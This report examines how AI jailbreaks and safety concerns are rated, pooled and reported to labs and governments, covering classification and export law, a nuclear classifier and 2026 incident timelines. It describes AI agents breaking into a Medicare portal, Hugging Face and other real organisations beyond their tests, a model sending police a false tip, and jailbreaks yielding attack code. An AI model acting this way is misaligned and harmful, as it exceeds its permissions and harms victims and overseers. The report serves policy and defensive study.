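Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same output would score zero, since every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the rater compared.

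The Frontier Model Forum later published a similar draft, which was open for comment until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores much the same four qualities from zero to three, and the gain over existing tools sets both an upper and a lower limit on the final rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that gets a zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary procedures should deal with it.

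This reassurance matters because rating by gain can give labs a reason to leave a shared weakness open. If several labs' models have the same weakness, each lab can truthfully rate its own bypass as adding nothing. People can also disagree about whether a bypass adds anything, as they did in the dispute behind Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that labs themselves grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reputational reason to grade them low. They want labs to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and to allow appeals to an independent expert. Until that happens, the tester should record the facts behind her rating so that someone else can rate the bypass again.

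Both drafts cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking. For a reliability concern, such as an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, gain over other tools is irrelevant. The reader needs to know what the agent touched, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how many other customers run the same system.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

A severity rating describes how bad a flaw would be if it were real. The reader also needs to know how likely that is and how good the evidence is. US intelligence agencies have a common rule for this, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) It gives each expression of likelihood a range:

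| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, including the number and quality of sources. One analyst may give a flaw a roughly even chance because many careful tests gave conflicting results, and another may do so because nobody has run any tests. One new test should change the second analyst's estimate much more than the first's. To keep the two ideas separate, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The tester could write that an outsider is likely to be able to repeat her bypass, and then, in a new sentence, that her confidence is moderate because nobody has checked her work.

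The directive doesn't define "high" or "moderate" confidence. According to National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have used such levels inconsistently as a result. A lab engineer is even less likely to know what an agency means by "moderate", so the agency's reason for choosing that level is more useful than the level itself.

ODNI also requires analysts to separate what they observed from what they assumed and concluded, and to consider other explanations. The tester observed that the code ran on her test controller. She assumed that controllers in real substations behave the same way, and she concluded that an attacker could use the code. The code may have run only because her controller's protections were off. She should mention that possibility and say what would change her mind, such as a failed run on a controller with its protections on. The lab or an electricity company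 could then run that test.

### Combining weak evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of models like this one have a certain serious flaw, and that three bodies each hold a piece of evidence about whether this model has it. The lab has odd entries in its logs, CAISI has a strange test result, and CISA has a complaint from an electricity company. Each piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. For instance, a complaint like CISA's might turn up for 40% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones.

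Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in odds. Multiply the odds before the evidence by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the flaw exists:

- A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49.
- One piece of evidence makes the odds 4 to 49, or about 7.5%.
- Three independent pieces make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 49, or about 57%.

If the three bodies work separately, each will conclude that the suspected flaw is probably not there, and can reasonably turn to something more pressing. By pooling their evidence, they would find that the flaw is more likely than not to exist.

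Passing on only their conclusions would make matters worse. The three bodies' combined evidence makes the flaw "likely", but each body would call it "very unlikely" in ODNI's terms, and an official who collected all three reports would feel reassured. To combine the reports correctly, the official needs to know how probable each body thought the flaw was before considering its own evidence, and how strongly that evidence points to a flaw.

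The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 0.5% of models had such a flaw, the same three pieces of evidence would bring the probability to about 24%. Pooling also tends to overstate the probability if people send in only their suspicions. If a fourth body tested the model and found nothing, a result half as likely when the flaw exists as when it doesn't, the probability would fall from 57% to about 40%. But bodies that find nothing seldom write a report, so whoever pools the reports should ask who looked and found nothing.

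The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose all three bodies had heard about the substation tester's experiment. She wrote to the lab, her employer told CISA, and a colleague mentioned it to someone at CAISI. All three files would then describe the same experiment, and the right answer would still be 7.5%. An official who treated the files as separate evidence would arrive at 57% and overstate the odds sixteenfold. If only two of the three files had a common source, the answer would be about 25%.

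Dependence can be harder to spot than this. Two bodies may run their own tests but copy the same script or use the same faulty measuring software, so that one mistake produces both results. Together, their results are then stronger evidence than one test but weaker than two independent tests.

A report should say where the observation came from, and anyone who forwards it should keep the original reference number. The first recipient can protect the observer's identity by keeping the name and passing on only the number. However, Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymity. Later readers also can't judge a source from a reference number alone. ODNI asks analysts to describe a source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, and a reporter can usually do this without giving a name.

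Better sharing makes the numbering more important. FLARE-AI can send one report to several labs, agencies and databases at once, so the reporter doesn't have to fill in a form for each. Months later, those recipients may mention the report to one another as if it were new information.

### Reporting early or late

The tester could write to the lab after her first success, or wait until she has finished 200 attempts and the comparison. An early report gives the lab more time, but it is more likely to be wrong, and someone has to spend effort or money responding to it.

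How much evidence she needs depends on what she asks the recipient to do. Let C be the net loss from responding when there is no flaw, and B the net benefit from responding when there is one. Responding is worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is above C ÷ (C + B). Suppose that keeping the logs loses 1 unit if the alarm is false and gains 30 if it is real. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%. If withdrawing the model loses 100 and gains 200, the threshold is 33%. If the probability of a flaw is 7.5%, the lab should keep its logs and leave the model running. At 57%, it should keep the logs and withdraw the model.

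An early report can therefore be worth sending if it asks for something that takes little effort, such as keeping the logs that agencies lacked in the Orion case. But this calculation leaves out effects on later reports. At a 7.5% chance of a real flaw, there are about 12 false alarms for every real flaw, and each false alarm takes up an engineer's time. Fixes can also hurt ordinary users. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

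The greater danger is that recipients stop paying attention. In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that recipients will miss important reports if the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, and that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports when the rules assume the cause is already known. The Forum would leave near misses and early signals to voluntary channels. Narrow definitions suit the labs it represents, but the overloaded engineers at SolarWinds had much the same problem.

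Suppose senders have 100 early suspicions, 8 of them correct, and a team can investigate 25 a month. If the senders report all 100 at once and the team can't sort them, it will find about 2 of the real flaws in the first month. If the senders first spend a month testing and then send only the 20 strongest, which include 7 of the real flaws, the team will find all 7, but a month later. If they instead report everything at once and state the severity, evidence and confidence clearly enough for the team to put 6 of the real flaws among its first 25, it will find those 6 in the first month. The numbers are again invented, but they show how clear labelling can provide much of the benefit of waiting without the delay.

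In most cases, the tester should send a short early report to the lab, which can check it fastest. The report should say plainly that the evidence is weak and ask for something that takes little effort. She can follow it with the full results under the same reference number, or withdraw it if the trick turns out not to work. ODNI similarly requires intelligence analysts to report in time for readers to act and to explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. Waiting is better when another afternoon of tests would settle the question and nothing will be lost in the meantime. If the logs are about to expire or somebody is already using the trick, she should write at once.

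Senders can lose interest too if they hear nothing back. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is his account alone, and the company may have acted without telling him. A short reply giving the outcome would encourage senders to report again and help them learn which suspicions are worth reporting.

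## Deciding who may be told

A lab may rate the substation tester's report as minor because nobody there knows of an attacker who needs the code. Suppose an NSA analyst knows of one from intercepted messages in which a hostile group complains that its own code won't run on that type of controller. One sentence from him would move the bypass to the top of the lab's queue, but he needs permission to share it. The official deciding must consider the information's classification level, the recipient's clearance and need to know, and the consent of the agency that produced it. The recipient also needs an approved place and computer for reading it.

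### The legal test

Most of these conditions come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Obama. The order still defined the rules in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises classification from within the National Archives.)

Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to describe the damage, and if they have significant doubt about which level applies, they must choose the lower one. They may not classify something to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

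The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the tester's report is not classified merely because it describes an attack on a substation. But officials may classify a collection of unclassified items that together reveal something no single item does. Once an agency holds all the log entries, test results and complaints that together make a flaw look likely, the collection could become classified.

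An agency must have found the recipient eligible for access, which is usually called having a clearance. The recipient must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which under the order means requiring the information to perform or assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer repairing a commercial product doesn't obviously fit. The official would have to argue that protecting the electricity grid is such a function and that her repair assists it.

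An agency may pass information to another agency, or to what the order calls a "U.S. entity", without the originating agency's consent if the recipient meets the access conditions and the originator hasn't marked the document as requiring its approval. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON, for "originator controlled". If the analyst's report is marked ORCON, CISA can't forward it without the NSA's approval. Private companies that form part of the country's critical infrastructure count as U.S. entities, so an electricity company probably qualifies. The order, written in 2009, doesn't mention AI labs, so a cautious official could doubt that they qualify.

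The last condition covers where classified information may be kept. Nobody may take it off official premises without authorisation, and any system that holds it must keep unauthorised people out. Anyone who sends it outside the executive branch must make sure it gets equivalent protection there, which a lab's ordinary email and bug tracker don't provide.

In an emergency, an agency head can authorise disclosure to people without clearances, even when the document carries the originator's mark. The emergency must involve an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland. The agency must reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly tell the originator. Disclosure would be justified if a group were about to black out a city, but might not be if the group were still struggling with its code.

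A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear weapons information and takes precedence over the order. The Act's main category, Restricted Data, includes the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Such data is classified from the moment it exists, without an official's decision, and the order's time limits on secrecy don't apply. An accurate weapon design might therefore be Restricted Data as soon as a model writes it, even if the model was never given any government secrets.

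### How long a clearance takes

A lab can't get engineers cleared in advance in case a warning arrives, because agencies must establish a need for access before they start the clearance procedure. Engineers without clearance must therefore wait for it after the need arises.

ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, reported that a first Top Secret clearance at defence contractors and other companies took an average of 243 days in the spring of 2026. Starting the case took 20 days, the background investigation 97, and the decision 126. A first Secret clearance took an average of 197 days, including 117 for the decision. The table compares these averages with older figures from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and government-wide figures from *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a report by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal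 vetting.

| Applicants | Period | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | April–June 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |
| Industry | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |

The newer industry figures include the slowest tenth of cases, so the rise doesn't prove that the process has slowed. The government-wide averages are a poor guide for a lab because they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains. But the queue of pending investigations at the main vetting agency did grow, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*.

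These waits are long by the standards of AI development. If an engineer's Top Secret application started on the first day of the June 2026 order's 30-day access period and took the average time, the decision would come about seven months after the period ended.

### Why labs fit badly

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects the group of cleared people at labs to stay small and limited to US citizens. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she also says it is unrealistic to spread sensitive information widely through companies that employ many non-citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. The share who can't get a clearance must be lower, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens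 and Americans who studied abroad. But on a team of six with one non-citizen, five people could be told about a concern that they couldn't discuss with the sixth.

Some labs presumably have cleared staff. In May 2026, OpenAI and Google were among eight companies that agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Those employees' need to know for that work doesn't entitle them to intelligence about a group that attacks substations.

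Suppose the lab has one cleared manager, and the NSA briefs her. She now knows which type of controller the group wants to attack, but she may not tell the engineers who maintain the safeguards. Anything that restates or paraphrases classified information is also classified, so a filter rule that names the controller because of the briefing couldn't go on the ordinary servers where the filter has to run. She could tell the engineers, without explaining why, to block all questions about substation equipment. But this would also block the electricity companies that use the model for repairs, and the engineers couldn't check whether it stopped the attack she was warned about.

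### When talking to a colleague is an export

Export law restricts some unclassified information, and it can apply even between colleagues in the same office. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technical information to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An American who shows a British colleague a controlled test result has exported it to Britain. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so a green-card holder may be allowed to read the result even though she can't get a security clearance.

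*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules that can apply to an AI lab's tests for biological weapons. The Commerce Department controls information with both civilian and military uses, such as unpublished methods for producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus. Labs can share some of this without a licence with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department controls information about military items, including germs modified for use as weapons. It requires authorisation for almost every release, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents.

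Either department can take a month or more to authorise a release, while labs try to finish their tests within weeks. A lab can get an authorisation that lasts several years, but only for named recipients and specified information.

Both sets of rules exempt published information. But a confidential test result isn't published, and a model can combine public facts into something that no publication contains. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports on tests of public models from four leading US developers. The testers asked only plain questions, and each model gave information that the State Department's rules would probably cover in at least one category of military equipment. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests are better evidence that labs face a legal problem than that the models are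 useful to weapon makers.

Export law can make silence "the safer course", as Hersman puts it. For example, an American tester at a lab might get a model to describe a new way of making a toxin, when the only person on her team who can judge whether it would work is a biologist from a country outside the Australia Group. If she shows him, the lab may have made an unlicensed export. Civil liability for that is strict, so the lab can be liable even if it acted in good faith, and some violations are crimes. If she instead closes the window and writes nothing down, she has released nothing to anyone.

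The tester could still describe the output to an American official, since that isn't an export. But the lab would then be reporting something it hadn't been able to assess, which few companies like to do. Sending the result to UK AISI could require a separate licence.

Staying silent also carries a legal risk, because the lab may be responsible for the exports if the public version of the model later gives the same method to users abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues see this as an advantage of the rules, since it gives labs a reason to look for dangerous output before release. However, the same rules discourage labs from discussing what they find.

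Other industries manage the problem with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Just Security recommends that labs adopt them, log the inputs and outputs of their internal models, and vet employees more strictly the more sensitive their access. Labs can still lose expertise under such a plan. The State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so labs would probably have to exclude them from some weapons tests.

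OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general authorisations that would let labs test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without a licence for each case. Bloomfield and colleagues want a safe harbour for approved organisations that work with screened specialists from low-risk countries, keep records and accept audits. Labs have had more reason to be careful since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

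### What secrecy protects

A warning detailed enough for an engineer to act on can also help an attacker. If the analyst's message named the controller, the trick and the mistake in the group's code, anyone who stole the message would know what to fix. Even the Law Reform Institute, which wants the rules relaxed, won't disclose which categories of equipment it asked about when it tested the four developers' models, because the list would show others where to look.

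Labs may not be able to keep such a message safe. CSET, which favours giving labs more intelligence, also considers their most advanced models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese government. An intruder who could copy a model's weights might well be able to read the security team's email.

The warning could also expose its source. If the hostile group learned that the lab had suddenly blocked questions about one unusual controller, it might guess that someone was reading its messages and change how it communicates. The NSA would then lose every later warning from that source, including some about worse threats. The Allies disguised what they learned from Enigma for the same reason. In July 2026, President Trump said that an official, Bill Pulte, could declassify whatever he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who warned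 that careless declassification could ruin tools for hacking adversaries, damage relations with other countries and get people killed.

These decisions also affect foreign partners. The 2009 order presumes that leaking another government's information causes damage, and requires American agencies to protect that information at least as well as the other government does. If a British warning leaked from an American lab, Britain might send fewer warnings.

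The government has been criticised both for sharing too little information and for protecting it too little. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had failed to combine what each of them knew, and called for much wider sharing. In 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had copied from classified systems. Manning had a clearance, and the systems let her read and copy far more than her job required.

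An agency can take both events into account by sharing selectively. The Commission was concerned with facts that didn't reach people who could have used them, while Manning's leak depended on access to whole archives. An agency can send one warning to two named engineers without giving the lab access to its files. It still takes a risk, but it knows what it could lose and who received the warning.

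### Ways to pass on a warning

The most common way to share intelligence without exposing its source is to put a tear line in the report. In an NSA analyst's report, the text above the line might name a hostile group and describe intercepted messages. The text below it might say only that hostile actors want working attack code for a certain type of controller. An official can release the lower part at a lower classification, or as unclassified text, without revealing how the NSA got the information.

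ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires intelligence agencies to include tear lines with most threat reports marked ORCON. If a report lacks one, or the text is too vague, another intelligence agency can ask for a new version and propose the wording. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer one about an imminent threat. It must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency. If the agencies still can't agree, the matter can go to the Director of National Intelligence.

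CAISI isn't an intelligence agency, so it would probably need a partner such as the NSA to make the request. The bigger drawback is that the lab gets less detail. It learns that the threat exists but perhaps not which prompts the group uses, and it can't judge the source for itself. The directive helps a little by requiring a label of "undetermined" or "potentially credible" for unevaluated domestic threats.

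Downgrading serves a different purpose, which is to release the details eventually. The official who classifies information must set a date or an event that ends its secrecy. If neither is clear, secrecy normally lasts 10 years but can last as long as 25. A release after 10 years would come too late to help a lab that may withdraw the model within two. The official could instead choose an event, such as the lab confirming a repair, but a source may still need protection after the flaw is gone.

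People who hold classified information may challenge its status, but the final appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office attributed more than half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Pentagon's outdated methods had led to incorrect classifications and trapped vital data, according to ExecutiveGov. He ordered a pilot of AI tools to help with classification decisions. Such tools could reduce routine errors, but an official would still have to judge how much harm a leak might do.

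One-time briefings are quicker. An agency gives a named person access to a single matter, perhaps for an afternoon in a government building. The person leaves without the document and is not allowed to discuss it with colleagues. If a question comes up during the repair a week later, she may need another appointment. Hersman sees these briefings as a supplement to a core of cleared experts.

A permanent cleared liaison can ask such questions regularly and learn what the agency means by its vaguer warnings. Hersman suggests temporary postings between government and labs, which would also help agencies that can't match the labs' salaries. But like the briefed manager, the liaison can't tell uncleared engineers what he knows. The lab also comes to depend on his judgement and can't easily check it. If he resigns, his replacement may have to wait eight months for a clearance. Hersman's larger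 proposal, a centre where cleared people from both sides would work together, would still need tear lines for everyone outside it.

An agency can keep its test questions secret by running the test itself in a classified setting and giving the lab only a score. The lab then learns whether it has a problem without learning the answers. But if the model scores 30 out of 100 on a test of dangerous knowledge, the engineers don't know which 30 questions it answered or whether the agency marked them correctly. They can change the safeguards and ask for another test, though after enough rounds they may have found changes that lower the score without making the model safer. The agency can limit the number of rounds, but that gives the engineers less guidance.

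For the substation case, a tear line and an offer of a briefing would probably be the best start. The lab mainly needs to know that the bypass is urgent, and the tester has already supplied the technical details.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found a way in 2025 to build a safeguard from knowledge they couldn't fully share. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to give it to Anthropic's team.

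Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Testing it was difficult because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly, and Anthropic adjusted it and repeated the process.

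In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the errors were therefore concerning prompts that it missed, and they made up 3.8% of the test. Since it missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, about 73% of the test prompts must have been concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

If the test used 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. By the Wilson formula used earlier for the tester's success rate, no false alarms in 81 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.5%. Real users also ask far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose they have 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 10 are dangerous. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 9 of the dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones.

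When Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons, which more people were discussing because of news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as talk about current events. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying messages without knowing that it was running. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses in real use, and Anthropic gives no figure for this.

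Anthropic's engineers can measure how well the classifier recognises the signs on the NNSA's list, but they can't tell which signs the NNSA left out because they were too secret. Only someone who knows those secrets can test for that gap. The method also took more than a year for one subject and one lab, though Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other labs could build their own classifiers with the NNSA. A method this slow suits a danger that changes slowly, such as the design of nuclear weapons, but a hostile group trying new tricks on a substation every week would require a much faster exchange.

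## Reporting from an AI lab to a government

A lab that finds a problem with its own model can usually tell a government without a clearance or an agency's consent. But it often has no clear duty to do so, so it chooses when to report and to whom. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew by mid-August but didn't tell the Australian government until September.

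### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Labs, researchers and governments share information to prevent harm, usually voluntarily and continuously. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, generally because a law requires it. The lab in the substation case would be sharing information if it described the repair-story trick to its competitors, and may have to report an incident if an attacker later uses the trick to black out a city.

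| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A member chooses to share a vulnerability, threat or capability of concern | None | Other member labs | Limits on use; safeguards for intellectual property and antitrust compliance |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | A company chooses to share signs of a cyber threat, or a defence against one | None | Federal agencies and other companies | Immunity from lawsuits over the sharing |
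| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, any suitable authority | Exemption from public-records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No immunity for the incident |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidentiality for trade secrets |

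The Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed their agreement in March 2025. A member may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards, tests or plans for handling incidents. It may therefore patch its own model against a jailbreak reported by a rival, but it may not use the report for product ideas.

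In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to write guidance and build test datasets of biology and hacking prompts that could serve good or bad ends. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at its members, but it hasn't published the number of reports or an example of a lab fixing a flaw because another lab warned it, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement has achieved. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments, so a concern that a lab shares under the agreement reaches its rivals but may not reach any agency.

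The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does cover agencies. (This report calls it the 2015 Act because its common abbreviation, CISA, is also the agency's name.) Its safe harbour protects companies from being sued for sharing signs of cyber threats with the government or each other, if they follow the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal data. Competitors may exchange this threat information without breaking antitrust law, and the government can't release it under freedom-of-information rules.

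This safe harbour covers only the act of sharing. If a lab tells an agency that its AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company can't sue the lab for telling the agency, but it can still sue over the break-in. Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computers, so it probably covers a jailbreak that produces attack code, but probably not a model's recipe for a toxin or repeated made-up medical results in its output.

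The Act also keeps expiring. It was due to expire in September 2025, lapsed briefly that autumn and lapsed again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026 and later to 11 December, which was still the expiry date when Bureaucracy Times published *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* on 23 November 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing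 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A lab's lawyers would find it hard to approve a permanent arrangement with an agency when the Act's protection expires every few months.

The mandatory laws set firm deadlines for a narrow range of events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
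- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property, the environment or one person's health; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives labs 2 days to report disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

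None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, and the EU's Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened while labs were training or testing models, when a reporting law aimed at products and physical injury is least likely to apply.

In October 2026, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify the organisations their models had affected and to fix the problems. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report drawing on Bloomberg, describes this as a call in one place and an obligation in another. Without a stated legal basis, a lab can't tell what would happen if it didn't comply.

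### The 2026 incidents on one timeline

The table gives the detection lag and the notification lag for each incident, as far as the published dates allow.

| Incident | Event | Lab learned | Affected party told | Public told | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
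| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 7–9 days | None |
| OpenAI: test run by Irregular | No date from OpenAI | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Unknown | 6 days at most |
| Anthropic: first three breaches | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | About 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days for those it could reach |
| Anthropic: fourth breach | January | August | By September | September | 6–8 months | Unknown |
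| Google: three breaches | May | Late July | No date from Google | 18 September | About 8–13 weeks | Unknown |

The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The email came 83 days after the breach, counting from 19 June, the date in Australia when the agent got in. Accounts that date the breach to 18 June and the email to 10 September suggest 84 days because they mix two time zones.

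OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. Someone at OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days before the company reported it. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody noticed it until a routine check almost 36 hours later. After the weekend, the agency's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had got in.

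The news then spread slowly through the government, reaching the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute on 19 September, nine days after the email. That day, a minister's aide asked the agency's security chief whether he had involved the institute. He said no, because his team had concentrated on checking and containing the problem as a cyber incident. This was a reasonable priority for a team with a portal to fix, and they had rated the incident "low" in impact. But an agent that breaks into a government system while researching medical spending also raises the question of whether it can be trusted, and nobody had yet put that question to the institute, whose job was to answer it.

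The Hugging Face attack has the shortest detection lag in the table. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion itself and announced it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. It was unusual for a victim to detect the breach itself. When Anthropic first contacted the organisations its models had breached, the two it could reach hadn't detected anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without the email. When the victim hasn't noticed a breach, only the lab can start the repair, and the longer it waits, the longer others have to find and exploit the flaw.

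A lab that discovers an incident late can also miss a warning that its own controls are too weak. The Medicare breach happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been monitoring its agents closely enough to catch the breach, it would have had time to tighten its controls before the attack.

Later cases suggest that reporting delays can shrink, though not everywhere. OpenAI told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours because it had begun to monitor training runs in real time, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic was slower to report a small incident in which one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. It told the police only shortly before they made the incident public in October, according to Engadget's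 *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody wasted time on it, but a more plausible tip could have misled detectives for weeks.

### What Irregular and its clients knew

Most of the breaches in the table happened in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that labs hire to find out how well their unreleased models can hack. In its tests, a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company on a network that is meant to be closed. Some of these networks were connected to the internet by mistake, and models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real organisations.

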